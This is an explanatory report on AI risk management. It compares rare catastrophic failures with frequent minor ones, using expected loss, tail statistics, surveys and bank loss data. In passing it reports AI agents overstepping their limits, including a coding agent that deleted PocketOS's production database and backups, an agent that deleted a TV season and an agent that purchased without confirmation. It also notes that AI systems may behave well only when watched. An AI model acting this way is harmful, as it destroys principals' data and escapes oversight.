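# Rare Catastrophic and Frequent Minor Failures in AI Risk Management

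## What does it mean to weigh rare catastrophes against frequent small failures?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems face failures of very different sizes. Most are small, such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours or a summary leaving out a figure, and somebody notices and corrects them. A few are large enough to close a company or injure many people. Time spent preventing one kind cannot be spent preventing the other, and the people who protect an organisation against severe loss tend to rank the two differently from the people who use AI in their work. Most of the terms for comparing them come from banking, insurance and safety engineering.

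Banks treat both kinds of failure as operational risk. *Operational risk* (2026), guidelines from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, defines this as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed processes, people or systems, or from events outside the bank. The definition includes legal risk, which covers fines, penalties and private settlements under the Committee's *Definitions and application*, but excludes damage to reputation. A chatbot that embarrasses its owner without costing any money therefore falls outside the definition, even if the embarrassment matters a good deal to the owner.

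Any kind of failure can be described by its frequency, which is how often it happens per task or per year, and its severity, which is how much harm or cost one failure causes. Frequency multiplied by average severity gives the expected loss, which is the average loss per year over the long run. The tail is the rare, most severe end of the range of possible losses.

The same product appears in research on AI agents, which are systems that take an instruction in ordinary language, make a plan and act on it with little or no human oversight. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score an agent's safety by multiplying the probability that it breaks a constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations, by the average severity of the breaches, which they rate at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits low-severity breaches (0.25) in 40% of its tasks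 and one that commits high-severity breaches (1) in 10% both come out at 0.1, though few people would be indifferent between them.

A minor failure is an error that is easy to absorb or correct when it happens once. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy and the airline had to honour the discount, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues recount in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI agents. OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without its user's confirmation, one of several incidents that Rabanser and colleagues list.

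Other errors do far more damage. An AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire upcoming season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a coding agent that misread a routine task at PocketOS, a car rental software startup. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage.

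Severe failures can come from mistakes as ordinary as those behind minor ones. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) attributes much of the difference in severity to what the system can do. When a chatbot misunderstands a request, the user sees the error and discards the answer, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. An agent with the same misunderstanding may delete a record or send a payment, then take several more steps based on the wrong assumption before anyone looks.

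### A worked example

Suppose a firm's agent handles 1 million tasks a year and makes a minor error in 2% of them. If each error costs $10 to fix, the 20,000 errors cost $200,000 a year. Suppose also that one task in 10 million goes so badly wrong that the firm loses $50 million. The firm should expect one such loss a decade on average, or $5 million a year. The rare failure therefore accounts for about 96% of the total expected loss of $5.2 million a year.

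The firm will seldom see the large loss, though. If tasks fail independently, the chance of a year without it is (1 − 1/10,000,000) raised to the power of 1,000,000, or about 90%. In those years the firm loses only $200,000 to minor errors. A manager who judged the agent by a typical year would miss nearly all of its long-run cost.

If the large loss occurred in one task in a billion instead of one in 10 million, its expected cost would fall to $50,000 a year. The minor errors would still cost $200,000 a year, so the ranking would reverse and they would make up 80% of the total.

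| | Minor errors | Large loss, 1 in 10 million tasks | Large loss, 1 in 1 billion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number per year | 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Cost of each | $10 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected loss per year | $200,000 | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Chance of a year without one | practically nil | about 90% | 99.9% |

The two kinds of failure have the same expected cost when the large loss strikes one task in 250 million. Which deserves more attention in this example therefore depends on whether the true rate is above or below that figure, and the firm cannot determine this from its own records. Three years without a large loss, or 3 million tasks, would have a probability of 74% if the rate were one in 10 million and 99.7% if it were one in a billion. Such a record would shift the odds between the two rates by a factor of only about 1.3, while the expected losses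 differ by a factor of 100.

Two people can therefore agree on every entry in the accounts, and on the arithmetic, and still disagree about which failure matters more. Many disputes between risk managers and the users of AI are probably of this kind. A firm also cannot simply assume that its rate of catastrophic failure is comfortably low. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An hour of flight is not a task, so the number does not apply directly to AI tasks, but it gives an idea of how demanding "one in a billion" is.

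The example is also simplified, because every severe loss in it is the same size. Real severe losses vary in size, and statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when a few extreme ones can make up much of the total.

### Measures of a bad year

At the higher rate, the firm's expected loss is $5.2 million a year, but in any given year it pays either about $200,000 or at least $50 million. Financial firms commonly use two measures to describe the bad years separately.

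Value at risk is the loss a firm will not exceed over a given period, at a given level of confidence. Hull's *VAR versus expected shortfall* gives the example of a bank whose 10-day value at risk at 99% confidence is $3 million, which means it has a 1% chance of losing more than that in ten days. Value at risk doesn't measure how much more the bank could lose.

Expected shortfall fills that gap. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology* defines it as the average of the losses beyond the value at risk, so at the 99% level it is the average loss across the worst 1% of cases.

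For the agent, the two measures can differ widely. At 90% confidence and the higher rate, the one-year value at risk is barely above $200,000, because the large loss occurs in slightly fewer than one year in ten and so falls just outside the 90% cutoff. The expected shortfall at the same level is about $50 million. Even at a rate of one in a billion, the average loss across the worst 1% of years is about $5.2 million, more than twenty times the annual cost of minor errors. Two firms with identical figures could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one looks at expected loss and the other at expected shortfall.

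### Whose catastrophe?

In the first meaning, a catastrophic failure is one that could ruin the organisation that suffers it, so the threshold depends on how much the organisation can afford to lose. A $50 million loss would put most startups out of business, but a large bank could survive it.

The second meaning is mass harm to society, for which the thresholds are fixed. *California SB 53* (2025), which regulates developers of the most compute-intensive AI models, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or an act such as murder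 or theft without meaningful human oversight. Because the harm must come from a single incident, 100 million separate $10 errors would not count, even though they would also cost $1 billion in total.

Trout and colleagues explain that insurers call a rare event catastrophic when it costs roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In their study, they reserve the term "societal-scale" for losses above $50 billion, and they expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for such losses. They estimate that the attacks of September 2001 cost the United States about $150 billion and the COVID-19 pandemic about $20 trillion.

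The $50 million loss in the worked example is a twentieth of California's property threshold and a thousandth of the societal one. It could destroy the firm without counting as a catastrophe in public policy. Conversely, a wealthy developer might survive a disaster in which its model contributed to the deaths of many strangers. Ruin harms the organisation that chose to take the risk, among others, whereas most of the people hurt by mass harm never had a say. An argument for giving extra weight to one does not automatically apply to the other, so it helps to ask which one a speaker means.

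### The people involved and what they put first

The parties in the PocketOS case were fairly typical. Anthropic trained the underlying model and Cursor supplied the coding agent that ran on it. Both are developers, a term that covers organisations that train or supply AI models. PocketOS used the agent, so it is the adopter, which laws often call the "deployer". Users are the people who work with a system or are served by it, here the staff of PocketOS and, indirectly, its car rental customers. Other companies can affect the size of a loss without supplying any AI. According to the founder, as reported in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the cloud provider Railway let the command that deleted the database also erase the backups.

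A risk manager's job is to guard an organisation or the public against severe loss. In a bank, this person usually works outside the business units. The Basel Committee expects those units to identify and control their own operational risks, and a separate risk function to form an independent view and challenge them. It also expects the board to decide in advance how much risk, and what types, the bank is willing to accept. The safety team at an AI developer does comparable work, but its concerns include mass harm as well as losses to the company.

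The risk manager puts the catastrophe first because it cannot be undone. A firm that has made 20,000 minor errors still exists and can fix them, but a ruined firm cannot earn the money back, and nobody can compensate the dead. Good average performance can hide this risk, since an agent can behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. For that reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate hard constraint.

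Recent trends give the risk manager some support. Trout and colleagues report that from 2023 to 2025 an index of AI incidents grew by about 100% a year while an index of usage grew by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. Over the same period, the worst cases went from an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths and over lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. An adopter who watched only the incident rate would have seen steady improvement and missed this change in severity. They warn that their data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and a lawsuit does not prove a loss.

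The adopter, who puts small failures first, also has a serious case. Minor errors are certain, and they cause losses every day. They also determine whether the system saves any work, since an assistant whose every answer needs checking may save none. In an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people worldwide, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, the most common concern about AI was unreliability and the checking it requires. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions.

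An adopter can also count minor errors, try a remedy and find out within weeks whether it worked. Halving 20,000 errors a year produces an obvious drop, while halving a one-in-a-billion risk produces no visible change in the lifetime of the firm. If the risk is that small, a manager who deals with it first is addressing only a fifth of the expected loss. How much to spend on either problem also depends on what the remedies cost and how well they work.

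## Why do risk managers and adopters set different priorities?

### What users and companies report

The largest survey of users' worries is *What 81,000 people want from AI*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. During one week in December 2025, an AI interviewer questioned 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries, and software built on Claude sorted their answers. About 27% of respondents mentioned unreliability, the most common concern, including invented facts, fake citations and the burden of checking everything. Jobs and the economy, and the loss of human autonomy, followed at 22% each. Only 13% mentioned malicious uses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and 6.7% mentioned existential risks such as an AI that nobody can control.

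Those percentages measure how often people raised a worry, not how much it troubled them. Respondents had 2.3 concerns on average, and unreliability was not the main one for many of them. The ranking also depends on who is surveyed. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 members of the American public, the most common fears were job loss (64%) and dependence on AI for thinking (56%).

Surveys of companies disagree widely about how common AI problems are. In its latest survey, the accounting and consulting firm EY found that 98% of companies had suffered financial losses linked to AI risks, averaging an estimated $4.9 million. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), only about 8% of roughly 500 organisations reported any AI-related incident. The gap probably comes from what each firm counted. EY includes time and money sunk into pilot projects, which few people would call an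 incident.

Surveys also differ on which kind of problem is most common. In McKinsey's broader 2025 survey, 30% of respondents had experienced problems with inaccuracy, 10% with cybersecurity and 8% with regulatory compliance, according to IDM's *McKinsey: Few Organisations Fully Scaling AI Despite Uptake*. Insurance Journal's *Responsible AI Deployment Linked to Better Business Outcomes* (2025) reported that breaches of AI regulations ranked first in EY's survey that year (57%), ahead of damage to sustainability goals and biased outputs.

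IBM has newer figures for AI agents, from a survey of 2,000 technology executives between January and April 2026. Their organisations had averaged 54 agent incidents in the previous year, of which 17%, or about nine, were high severity, according to Rallies' *IBM Study* (2026).

### What risk managers and AI experts report

Every year the trade publication Risk.net polls senior risk managers in finance on the largest operational risks. In *Top 10 op risks 2026* (2026), cyber risk came first and third-party risk, which covers suppliers and outsourcing, came third. AI risk entered the list in fifth place, after receiving only a handful of write-in votes in 2025. The voters were comparing AI with other operational risks, so the result doesn't show how they would rank a chatbot's daily errors against a ruinous one. They seem to vote more on what could happen than on past losses. Risk.net's *Top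 10 Op Risks* page lists a 2025 article headlined "Why cyber risk looms larger than its losses".

AI experts have considered much larger harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions over several rounds and read each other's anonymous answers and reasons in between. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. The panel overlaps somewhat with the risk managers, since its members include practitioners from financial services, according to the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

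The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those within their expertise. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the five years to 2030. "Substantial", the middle level, covers up to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million, which includes the $50 million loss in the worked example. "Severe" extends to 1 million deaths or $10 billion. "Catastrophic" means more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

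The experts gave two sets of estimates, one assuming no new AI-specific precautions and the other assuming that governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. With them, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

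| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races to deploy AI | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These numbers are averages of opinion and may be too high. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those estimates are for far larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths.

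Combining the percentages would also be a mistake, because the risks probably share causes and the researchers never asked for a joint probability. Treating eighteen risks of 10% each as independent would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. A catastrophe on this scale can also build up from many small effects rather than come from a single rare event. Environmental harm and inequality, two of the five risks that stayed above 10%, can both develop this way.

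These lists differ partly because they come from different questions. Anthropic asked its users how AI might develop in ways contrary to their values, Risk.net asked about a financial firm's operational risks in general, and Saeri and colleagues asked about harm to the world over five years. The rest of the difference probably comes from what people see in their positions, what they have to answer for, who bears the consequences of failures, and how far ahead they look.

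### Who sees the rare failures

Suppose, as in the worked example, that 2% of tasks contain a minor error and one task in 10 million fails catastrophically. An adopter that runs 1 million tasks a year has about a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one catastrophic failure that year. A developer that serves 1,000 such adopters should see about 100 a year. An employee who gives the system 20 tasks a day, 250 days a year, will almost certainly never see one.

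| | Employee | Adopter | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 5,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Minor errors per year | 100 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Catastrophic failures expected per year | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 0.05% | 9.5% | practically certain |

Of the 1,000 adopters, about 905 would have no catastrophic failure during the year, 90 would have one and five would have two or more. Most adopters would therefore experience no serious harm from the system that year, while the developer would hear of a new catastrophic failure about twice a week.

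The developer could also estimate the failure rate, which a single adopter cannot do from its own records. If the rate were one failure in a billion tasks, the developer would expect one case a year instead of 100. A month of data would almost be enough to tell which rate was right, because at the higher rate the chance of a month with no cases is only about 0.02%.

All this assumes that adopters report their failures to the developer, but some will keep quiet out of embarrassment or on legal advice. It also assumes that failures are independent. If a faulty update can hit many adopters at once, the developer may see no failures for years and then hundreds in a day.

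The arithmetic explains the outlook of a developer's safety team better than that of a bank's risk manager. A bank is a single adopter, and its risk manager sees no more catastrophic AI failures than anyone else there. The risk manager has to learn about them from other firms' experience, through industry polls like Risk.net's or press reports of cases like PocketOS.

Anthropic's interviews fit the arithmetic fairly well. Of the 37% of respondents who discussed unreliability as a harm, 79% had experienced it themselves. Of the 18% who discussed people losing work to AI, only about a fifth had seen it happen. More generally, Anthropic found that people spoke from experience about immediate, personal effects and speculated about slower, society-wide ones.

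### What each group has to answer for

Managers who adopt AI are under pressure to show gains. ABA Journal's *Company execs who don't deliver on AI may face job risks* describes a survey for the software company Dataiku in which 74% of chief information officers thought their jobs would be at risk if AI did not deliver measurable gains. Nearly half reported to their boards on AI's performance every month. The gains are often hard to find. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that about 80% of respondents' organisations wanted efficiency from AI, but only 37% of respondents could attribute any operating profit to it.

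A manager in this position can report fewer minor errors next month, whereas safeguards against a rare disaster may only seem to slow the system down.

Risk managers have nearly the opposite incentives to adopters. Boards rarely credit them for time saved in customer service, but will want an explanation if the firm collapses. Caution also creates little work or delay for risk managers, because other departments do the extra checking and wait for the approvals. These incentives can bias risk managers towards controls whose burden outweighs the harm they prevent, just as monthly reporting can bias adopters towards neglecting rare catastrophic failures.

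Risk managers' greater caution does not seem to come from a better understanding of AI. In EY's 2025 survey, only 11% of chief risk officers correctly identified which controls suit five AI risks, slightly below the 12% average for senior executives, Insurance Journal reported.

### Who bears the loss

The extra work caused by a minor error falls first on whoever has to catch it, who is seldom the person who chose the system. Among middle managers and staff without management duties, 47% told Tinkoff and colleagues that AI had caused them some strain, such as mental fatigue or feeling overwhelmed by its output. Among executives and senior managers, the figure was 31%. Senior people may therefore underestimate the burden of small failures, because accounts rarely record separately the time staff spend on checking.

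Catastrophic failures can hurt people who have no connection with the firm. The Delphi panel rated users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all 24 risks, but no more than moderately responsible for dealing with them. The experts gave the most responsibility to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and to the developers of general-purpose models. They rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly to lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage.

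An organisation that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing harm to others, especially where its liability would exceed its assets. Competition makes this worse because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, a developer that slows down to add safeguards bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while the benefits go to society at large. They note that in aviation and medicine, as in AI, the public is the most exposed party, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for prevention. Those industries have mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to compensate for this mismatch, but such arrangements are new or missing in AI.

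A risk manager whose job is to protect a bank has good reason to worry about the bank's ruin, but no professional reason to worry about mass harm that the bank will not pay for.

### How far ahead each group looks

Adopters often want results within a year. In a survey reported by Associations Now (2026), 58% of executives expected measurable returns from AI in the next year through revenue growth, and 47% through time savings. The adopter in the example has only a 9.5% chance of a catastrophic failure within a year, but a 26% chance over three years and an 86% chance over 20. A manager who changes jobs every three years can get credit for fast adoption and will probably leave the loss to a successor.

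Commenting on the Delphi study, Marcelo Lorenzetti, founder of the legal AI company SavvyLex, told TechTarget that organisations see the benefits of fast deployment at once, whereas many of the risks are delayed, spread out and hard to assign to one person or company. The researchers required the Delphi panel to think in five-year terms, so its answers show what experts expect when made to look that far ahead, but not whether they usually plan on that scale.

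### Average and worst-case performance in AI research

AI researchers are divided in a similar way. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that mainstream researchers try to improve average performance, usually on shared benchmarks, while safety researchers need to limit the worst outcome. A system that succeeds at 99.9% of its tasks would be excellent by the mainstream standard, but a safety researcher would want to know what happened in the other 0.1%.

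Navaie identifies the burden of proof as a separate difference. Researchers can show that a system can do something with examples of it succeeding, but no finite number of tests can show that it will never do something harmful, even when an attacker tries to provoke it. The system may also behave well only because it is being watched. In *Why AI agents are like staff you can't trust*, Mannix (2026) draws a related lesson for finance, that risk managers should take a more adversarial approach to generative AI.

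But safety researchers do not always follow their own standard. Navaie checked ten papers on alignment, which means keeping an AI system's objectives and behaviour acceptable. Only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. With ten papers and one person classifying them, the true share that reports worst cases could be anywhere from 17% to 69%. Even at 69%, nearly a third of alignment papers would lack such results.

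### Adopters who fear ruin, risk managers who deal with routine losses

Many adopters worry about severe failures. Nearly two-thirds of respondents to McKinsey's trust survey named security and risk concerns as the main barrier to using AI agents more widely, well ahead of technical limitations. Respondents also rated cybersecurity (72%) almost as relevant as inaccuracy (74%). However, McKinsey chose people who were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or investment, so some of these adopters were risk managers.

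Tinkoff and colleagues provide better evidence because they surveyed people at all levels. Of their respondents, 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. These respondents' organisations were much more likely than others to be working to prevent unauthorised actions by AI and attacks on technical vulnerabilities. Caution may have helped them succeed, but they were also far more likely to be using agents widely, so they may simply have faced greater risks.

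The users' complaint about unreliability can also cover serious errors. In Anthropic's interviews, people in law, finance, government and healthcare raised it at nearly twice the average rate, and nearly half of the lawyers had experienced it. A lawyer who catches a fake citation before filing loses a few minutes, but the consequences may be much worse if the judge finds it. Anthropic put both cases in the same category, so its top result cannot show that users care more about frequent minor failures than about rare severe ones.

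Risk managers often focus on the near future. In ORX's *Uncertainty dominates operational risk planning in the finance sector* (2026), an industry survey of more than 45 banks, insurers and asset managers, firms were shifting their attention to the next 6 to 12 months. The executives who want returns within a year have about the same horizon, which undermines the idea that risk managers look further ahead than adopters. Risk managers can still be thinking about ruin when they plan over this period, since a cyberattack could close a firm within six months.

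Experts also worry about some everyday problems more than their severity ratings suggest. When Saeri and colleagues let the whole panel choose its top three concerns, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth out of 24, although the specialists who rated the severity of this risk had placed it 20th.

Risk managers might also neglect the largest risks because smaller incidents take up their time. Organisations in the IBM survey averaged nine high-severity incidents a year, along with 45 lesser ones. "High severity" cannot generally mean ruin here, because the organisations were still operating when they answered the survey. But someone still has to investigate every incident, and a risk team that spends its year doing so may have little time left for a failure that has not yet happened.

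## How much of the total cost comes from a few severe failures?

The largest losses' share of the total cost depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get bigger. Researchers have found that a small fraction of failures caused much of the measured cost for both coding agents and banks, though the cost was far more concentrated at the banks.

### The Pareto distribution

Statisticians often describe large losses with the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is m, the chance that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is (m/x)^α, where the exponent α is called the tail index. Losses above $10,000 are a hundredth as common as losses above $1,000 when α = 2, and a tenth as common when α = 1, so a lower α means a heavier tail.

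The average loss is αm/(α − 1), which is finite only if α is greater than 1. To see why, sort the losses into groups that each cover a tenfold range, such as $10 to $100 and $100 to $1,000. At α = 2, each group contains a hundredth as many losses as the one below it, but those losses are ten times as large, so the group adds a tenth as much to the total and the sum converges. At α = 1, each group contains a tenth as many losses that are ten times as large, so every group adds the same amount and the sum grows without limit.

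Real losses are finite, so in practice an α of 1 or less means that the average depends on the size of the largest possible loss, which may be unknown. When α is only slightly above 1, small changes in α also change the average a lot. If the smallest loss is $10, the average is $30 at α = 1.5, $110 at α = 1.1 and $1,010 at α = 1.01.

The same formula gives the share of the total cost that comes from the worst events. Events with losses above x make up a fraction q = (m/x)^α of all events and account for a share (m/x)^(α − 1) of the total cost, so the costliest fraction q of events accounts for a share q^(1 − 1/α).

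| Tail index α | Share of cost from the costliest 10% | Share from the costliest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.16 | 73% | 53% |
| 1.05 | 90% | 80% |

The well-known "80/20 rule", under which 20% of causes produce 80% of outcomes, corresponds to an α of about 1.16.

Heavy tails also make the average loss hard to estimate. When losses vary only moderately, a firm needs about 100 times as much data to make its estimate ten times as accurate. At α = 1.5 it needs about 1,000 times as much, and at α = 1.1 about 100 billion times as much.

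### Mistakes by coding agents

In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (2026), Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke of Apollo Research estimated the cost of AI agents' mistakes in 25,400 coding sessions. The costliest 10% of sessions accounted for 57% of the estimated cost, and the costliest 1% for 20%.

The exponential distribution, in which large losses become rare very quickly, fitted these data much worse than the other distributions tested. If losses followed it, the costliest 10% would make up only 33% of the total and the costliest 1% about 6%. The two best fits were a plain Pareto distribution and a Pareto with a cut-off, in which losses follow the Pareto pattern up to a certain size and become rare much faster beyond it.

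The choice between the plain Pareto and the cut-off Pareto matters little for the sessions Apollo has already seen, but it matters a great deal for larger numbers. Among 10,000 times as many sessions, or 254 million, the costliest session would typically cost about $10,000 under the cut-off Pareto and about $760,000 under the plain Pareto. A small adopter may never run that many sessions. The developer in the earlier example, which handles a billion tasks a year, would run that many in about three months if each task were one session.

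Solving the share formula for α gives a rough check on whether a pure Pareto distribution fits (this calculation is not Apollo's). The 57% share implies an α of about 1.3 and the 20% share implies about 1.5, so a single pure Pareto cannot fit both. If it matched the 57% share, the costliest 1% of sessions would account for 32% of the cost instead of 20%.

A cut-off could explain the mismatch, since the most expensive sessions account for less of the total cost than the pattern among less expensive sessions predicts. But there are at least two other explanations. A sample from a heavy-tailed distribution usually misses the largest losses, which makes the top share look too small. The Pareto pattern may also apply only to the more expensive sessions, because many sessions probably contain no costly mistake. Within the costliest 10% of sessions, the two shares imply an α of about 1.8.

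Even under the plain Pareto, with α between 1.3 and 1.8, a ruinous $50 million loss would typically occur only once in about 60 billion to 500 billion sessions like these. The worked example assumed one in 10 million tasks, which would be much too pessimistic here. However, this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data and assumes that the agents keep doing the same work with the same access. A coding mistake in a research project can seldom cost $50 million, but an agent that makes payments for a bank might lose that much in an afternoon.

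### Why incident lists cannot settle the matter

Public lists of AI incidents cover a wider range of failures, but they usually count cases without estimating their cost. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, gathered from public posts. An AI model rated 40.7% of the reports as negligible, 38.1% as minor (a recoverable loss), 17.1% as significant (a real cost to recover) and 3.4% as severe (irreversible or critical harm).

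Those 121 severe cases could still account for most of the cost. Suppose that negligible incidents cost nothing and that a significant one costs ten times as much as a minor one. Severe incidents would then make up more than half of the total if their average cost was more than about 62 times that of a minor one. An irreversible loss could easily cost that much, but the reports contain no reliable figures to check this.

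Nobody has verified the reports either, and people do not report at random. Users rarely post publicly about trivial errors, so the true share of negligible incidents is probably much higher. But companies have good reasons to keep their worst failures quiet.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) shows that the method of collection can strongly affect such percentages. Of its 487 records, 184 (38%) involved actual harm. But 285 of the records were research demonstrations or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, and only five of those involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. A registry that gathered more demonstrations would therefore report a lower rate of harm even if agents behaved the same way. In a narrower primary group of 336 cases, 24% involved actual harm, but this is still a proportion of recorded cases and not the risk of using an agent.

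### Operational losses at banks

Banks have recorded their operational losses in money for many years. McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, studied 259,408 losses from 2010 to 2018 that 36 large US bank holding companies reported confidentially to the Federal Reserve. At the end of that period, the companies held about 82% of the US banking industry's assets. Earlier researchers who relied on public sources had data on only a few thousand losses, and those sources tend to omit large ones.

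Companies lost an average of $181 million a quarter, but the median quarterly loss was about $21 million. A few disasters account for the difference. McLemore and Mihov cite JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" trading scandal of 2012, which cost over $6.2 billion, as much as the average company lost in 34 quarters.

Their published averages imply that the largest 1% of losses made up about 82% of the total, and the largest 10% about 93%, when each loss is measured relative to the company's assets. By the share formula, α is then between 1.03 and 1.05, so close to 1 that the long-run average would be almost impossible to estimate from experience.

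These losses were of every kind, and most did not involve AI. About 70% of the money was lost through failures in client dealings and product design, a category that includes fines and legal settlements. The figures show how much of a large organisation's operational losses can come from a few severe failures, but AI failures need not follow the same pattern. The bank losses are much more concentrated than the costs of Apollo's coding sessions, perhaps because a bank has far more to lose than a programmer does in one session.

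McLemore and Mihov also left out losses below $20,000 because some companies did not collect them, so an AI error that costs $10 to correct would not appear in the data. Even so, each company would need about 18 million such errors a quarter to match the losses it recorded.

### Did AI make the banks' losses worse?

McLemore and Mihov measured companies' investment in AI by the share of employees with AI skills, which they took from an earlier study of online résumés. Companies with one standard deviation more AI investment had 24% higher losses relative to assets, or an extra $12 million a quarter for the median company in the sample, which had $174 billion in assets. They also had 22% to 30% more tail events, depending on whether these were defined as the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of losses.

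Most of the extra cost came from a few severe losses. In the regression results, the costliest 1% of losses accounted for about 84% of the increase and the costliest 10% for about 96%. These shares are almost the same as for the banks' losses in general, so AI investment seems to have been associated with more losses of the usual kind, in roughly the usual proportions.

Such a correlation could arise without AI causing any losses. A bank might hire AI specialists because it has suffered heavy losses, or ambitious managers might both invest in AI and take more risks. To address this, McLemore and Mihov used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects AI investment but should affect losses only through that investment. They used the share of each company's science and technology staff in 2010 who had graduated from universities with strong AI research. Companies usually keep recruiting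 from the same universities, so companies with links to these universities could hire AI specialists more easily when commercial interest in AI grew from about 2012.

The relationship remained, and the estimated effect was about twice as large as in the simple comparison. It also remained after accounting for links to universities that were strong in computer science more generally. But no test can prove that the old recruiting links weren't connected to higher losses in some other way, and 36 companies is a small sample for a method that needs a lot of data. The larger estimate might mean that the simple comparison understated the effect, or that the links also reflected something else about these companies.

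The size of AI investment's effect on banks' operational losses is less certain than its direction. In a short Richmond Fed article, *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?*, Mihov and McLemore (2025) estimate that losses rise 4% when AI investment rises 10%. The main regression in their paper implies a rise of only about 1.5% for a company with average losses and average AI staffing.

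Losses rose about a year after a company increased its AI investment, but did not clearly rise before the investment or in later years. The lack of a clear earlier rise counts against the idea that heavy losses led companies to hire AI staff. McLemore and Mihov think the rise was temporary, because new systems did not yet work well with old ones and staff were still learning to use them. That is plausible, but their estimates for the other years are imprecise, so there could still be a smaller lasting effect.

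The extra losses were concentrated at companies with weak risk management, which McLemore and Mihov measured with an index of how strong and independent each company's risk function was. Among companies above the median on the index, the estimates point to lower losses with more AI. But the index covered only 17 of the 36 companies. It also stopped in 2013, so the researchers had to assume that risk functions did not change over the next five years.

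McLemore and Mihov found that companies with more AI staff lost more to fraud by outsiders, problems with clients and system failures. They found no significant increase in losses from failed transactions and processing errors, the category closest to everyday mistakes in routine work, but the smallest of these losses would have fallen below the $20,000 threshold.

The data are from 2010 to 2018, before generative AI, when AI at a bank usually meant statistical models for jobs such as detecting fraud or assessing loans. Chatbots built on large language models and autonomous agents came later and may fail in other ways. The study is therefore better evidence that adopting a new technology can enlarge the tail of severe losses than of how much today's agents will enlarge it.

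Babina, Fedyk and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence Makes Firm Operating Performance Less Volatile* (2025) that firms that invested in AI had less variable operating results. This finding and McLemore and Mihov's can both be true, since better forecasts may smooth a firm's sales and earnings from year to year while the firm becomes more exposed to an occasional fraud or system failure. McLemore and Mihov warn against applying their result to other risks, and they cite evidence that AI helps banks reduce bad loans.

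### How total harm can rise while misbehaviour becomes rarer

Recent system cards, the documents in which developers publish test results for new models, report less frequent misbehaviour. Scheurer and colleagues argue that total harm may still be growing, because evaluations and training mostly target common failures, which do little damage. Those failures become rarer while severe incidents continue or get worse. They point out that in 2026 AI agents caused the most serious misalignment incidents to date, in which AI systems acted against what their developers or users intended.

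Suppose the firm in the worked example halves its minor errors, from 2% of tasks to 1%, and saves $100,000 a year, while the rate of $50 million losses rises by a tenth, from 1 to 1.1 per 10 million tasks. The number of failures falls by almost exactly half, but the expected loss rises by 8%, from $5.2 million to $5.6 million a year. A rise of only 2% in the rate of large losses would cancel the saving, and the firm could not realistically detect so small a change.

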